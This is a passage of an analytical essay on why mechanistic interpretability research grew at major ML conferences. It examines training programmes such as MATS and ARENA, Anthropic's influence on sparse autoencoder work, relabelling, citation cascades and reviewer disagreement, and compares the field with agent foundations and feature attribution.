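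According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in the programme since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers, which have been cited over 19,000 times. MATS says that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and it lists sparse autoencoders among the research agendas its fellows helped to develop. Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens and used to maintain TransformerLens, was a fellow under Neel Nanda. Nina Panickssery's MATS project on steering the language model Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in 2024.

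These figures cover all of AI safety, and they come from a page meant to attract applicants. They also don't show what the fellows would have done otherwise. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of that cohort's scholars said they would probably have spent the winter on independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% on alignment research with one. About a fifth would have been working at a technology company outside the field. The programme evidently brought in some new people and helped others do what they had already planned.

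MATS probably supplied only a small share of the conference papers directly. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who stayed on for another four months. Of these, 75% published their results in some form, and 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which comes to about 15 people. In the winter cohort, 37% of the scholars' talks were about mechanistic interpretability. If the same proportion applied to the accepted work, and each person had one paper, the cohort produced about six papers on the subject. Two such cohorts a year would produce about a dozen, compared with the 100 that Khanbayov and Kurban counted for 2025.

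This rough estimate is too high if some of the papers went to workshops or smaller conferences, and too low for later years because MATS has grown to more than 100 trainees a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. It also leaves out what alumni did after leaving, such as writing software that other people used or supervising students. These indirect effects could well be larger than the direct one.

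In 2024 the organisers of MATS thought that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented in the winter cohort and planned to move places towards evaluations, control and the oversight of AI systems. They worried that a programme with about 60 scholars, in a field of some 500 technical researchers, might steer the whole field by accident. The number of main-track papers on the subject nearly quadrupled the following year anyway. The organisers attributed the subject's large share of the cohort to strong interest from applicants and mentors, which suggests that the programme was responding to enthusiasm as much as creating it.

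MATS may have had more influence on where people published. At the end of the winter programme, over 60% of scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Their mentors thought 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. A young researcher in that position has a reason to turn a forum post into a conference submission.

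ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the technical skills that programmes like MATS expect. Open Philanthropy has supported it with grants, including one of about $1 million. Participants in the January 2026 round spent a week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability and reproduced results from key papers, including the circuit for choosing between two names. Their average self-rated confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of ten. They estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken about three weeks.

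*ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* records about 370 applications for 30 places, up from about 280 in the previous round. By the end of the course, four of the 29 participants were already in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and 24 more were applying or planning to. But the course spends as much time on reinforcement learning and on evaluations as it does on interpretability, so these numbers show demand for careers in AI safety more than for interpretability.

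### The pull of Anthropic

Prestige is harder to measure than money. If it mattered, researchers would probably have followed an idea from a famous laboratory and largely ignored the same idea from less famous people. The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looks a lot like this. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the community, and that its 2023 report on SAEs "inspired a flurry of followup work", of which they list 11 examples from 2024. They also cite seven papers on sparse representations that NLP researchers wrote from 2018 to 2023, which had not prompted a comparable amount of work.

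However, besides Anthropic's name, its report had detailed tests and thousands of features to browse, and the older NLP papers did not offer a general way to take apart a modern language model. A fairer comparison is with the small group that published on SAEs a few weeks before Anthropic. Its paper also did well, with acceptance at ICLR and many citations. But nearly everyone who read one of the two papers also heard of the other, so there is no way to tell how the smaller group's paper would have done on its own.

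Anthropic's attention has not made every idea popular. In 2022 its researchers proposed softmax linear units, a change to the transformer intended to make single neurons easier to interpret. Using them meant training a new language model, and few people did. SAEs, by contrast, work on existing models. Prestige can draw many researchers' attention to a method, but whether they write papers about it depends partly on how easily they can try it.

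A fashion set by leading laboratories should also fade when they lose interest. Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, but the number of studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues kept rising, though more slowly. But a project that began before the announcement could take a year or more to reach a conference, so the next two years of papers will be a better test.

### Old work under a new name

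NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that students need advisors and funders need people to fund, and that the newer community accounted for much of the growth in interpretability research. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wanted to recruit them could apply the label to an existing project without changing the work.

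Khanbayov and Kurban's data suggest that relabelling doesn't fully explain the rise, since it should have made older labels decline as the new one spread. The number of papers with the plain keyword "interpretability" grew 4.4-fold between 2022 and its highest later year, and Khanbayov and Kurban found no similar topic that shrank as mechanistic interpretability grew. This isn't conclusive, because a paper can carry both keywords, and an older label can lose papers to the new one while gaining even more from the general expansion of the conferences.

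In the audit of explainability papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the total rose from 243 in the earlier year to 368 in the later one, and the number of mechanistic papers rose from 41 to 92. If the mechanistic share had stayed at 17%, there would have been 62 mechanistic papers in the later year. Relabelling could therefore account for roughly 30 of the 51 additional mechanistic papers, but only if nobody had moved into the subject from other kinds of explainability research. Some people certainly had, so the real number is lower. Explainability papers that Gemini did not class as mechanistic also increased, from 202 to 276.

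Relabelling is also a form of recognition. Researchers don't rename their work after a subject that their colleagues look down on.

### How popularity feeds on itself

A subject can become popular just because it already looks popular. Economists call one version of this an information cascade. Suppose researchers choose between two methods one after another. Each has a private hunch about which is better, and each hunch is right two times in three. If the first two researchers both choose SAEs, a third whose own hunch favours the other method should still choose SAEs, because two hunches outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. From the third researcher on, each choice makes SAEs more popular but provides no new evidence about their quality.

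The first two hunches are both right in four cases out of nine and both wrong in one. So when the first two researchers agree, there is a one in five chance that they have misled everyone else, even though nobody has behaved foolishly. Real researchers are less likely to get stuck on a wrong answer, because they can run experiments and publish the results.

Conference review leaves room for fashion because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so random choices would have produced disagreement on about 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and one rejected about half of the papers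 that the other accepted.

This kind of disagreement does not by itself favour any subject. A mechanistic paper is as likely to benefit from it as to suffer, and over 100 papers the effects mostly average out. But when many decisions are close, a slight preference for a fashionable topic could change a good number of them.

Reviewer bias could explain only part of the rise. The conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. If mechanistic papers had an ordinary acceptance rate in 2023 and reviewers accepted every one in 2025, the same number of submissions would have produced four times as many accepted papers, but the actual increase was 7.7-fold. Raising the rate from 25% to 35%, already a remarkable bias, would have increased the number only 1.4-fold. Most of the increase must therefore have come from authors submitting more papers, as they also did at the subfield's workshop. If there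 was herding, it mainly affected what people chose to study.

Fashion may affect citations more than acceptance. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the 2014 papers and found that, among those accepted, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations. Either the reviewers could not recognise which papers would prove important, or citations depend on other things, such as a popular subject or a well-known author.

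Citations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced citations through 242 papers on the claim that the protein beta-amyloid damages muscle in a particular disease. Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to the original experiments, while six with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received 6%. Many later authors cited reviews that contained no data, and authors gradually came to present the hypothesis as fact.

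Research on SAEs shared some features with Greenberg's case, including a few very widely cited reports and many papers that mentioned them only in passing. Unlike in Greenberg's case, the criticism soon became prominent too. But nobody has yet traced the citations to see whether most authors who praise SAEs also mention the evidence against them. A study like Greenberg's would be fairly easy to do and show how far the subfield has corrected itself.

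### Two fields for comparison

Another way to judge these explanations is to look at fields that had some of the same advantages but not others.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. It shares funders and institutions with mechanistic interpretability. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the centre of this research. Open Philanthropy has also paid $200,000 towards a 2025 conference on theoretical alignment research, and MATS runs a separate track for the subject. Yet agent foundations appears in neither Khanbayov and Kurban's 20 most popular topics nor their list of ten fast-growing ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, said the benefits of mentoring at MATS were a new colleague and several valuable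 posts on the Alignment Forum. The field's results are mostly definitions and theorems. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but usually no experiment shows whether a definition suits real AI systems.

Feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output, is nearly the opposite case. Two of its methods, LIME and SHAP, are popular largely because of free software. LIME, from 2016, makes many small changes to an input, records the effect on the output, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together.

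Suppose a bank's model adds 10 points to a loan applicant's score for a good income alone, 20 for a steady job alone, and 50 for both. If income is counted first, it gets credit for 10 points and the job gets the other 40. If the job is counted first, it gets 20 and income gets 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income 20 points and the job 30.

Safety funders played no significant part in the success of the feature attribution methods LIME and SHAP. Yet feature attribution was about as common as mechanistic interpretability in the audit of conference papers, and far more common among the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. It stayed popular even after researchers found serious faults in it. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, which made the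 explanations look harmless.

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial money from AI safety funders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free software that is easy to start with | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Results that others can test by experiment | Many | Few | Many |
| Presence at the main conferences | Small, growing fast | Very small | Well established |

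AI safety funding was not enough to make agent foundations a conference subject, and feature attribution became one without it. Both cases fit the idea that software and testable results matter more than such funding. But the faults in LIME and SHAP show that a method can be easy to run and widely used without being reliable.

The comparison can't separate the effect of software from that of testable results, because the two fields that had one also had the other. It also doesn't account for other differences between the fields. From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private by default, so its absence from conferences was partly a choice. Agent foundations also requires unusual mathematical training and has no equivalent of the language-model boom to bring in students. Feature attribution had several years' head start, and it is useful to businesses that have to explain decisions to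 customers or regulators. Money may still have mattered a great deal to mechanistic interpretability when combined with its other advantages, for example by paying the people who wrote its tools.

Research on evaluating AI models would make a closer comparison. It has the same funders, produces results that others can check, and also deals with language models. It received 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in the 2024 tally, just as grants for other research were falling. If the number of papers on evaluations has since grown much faster than the number on mechanistic interpretability, the case that money explains the rise will look stronger.
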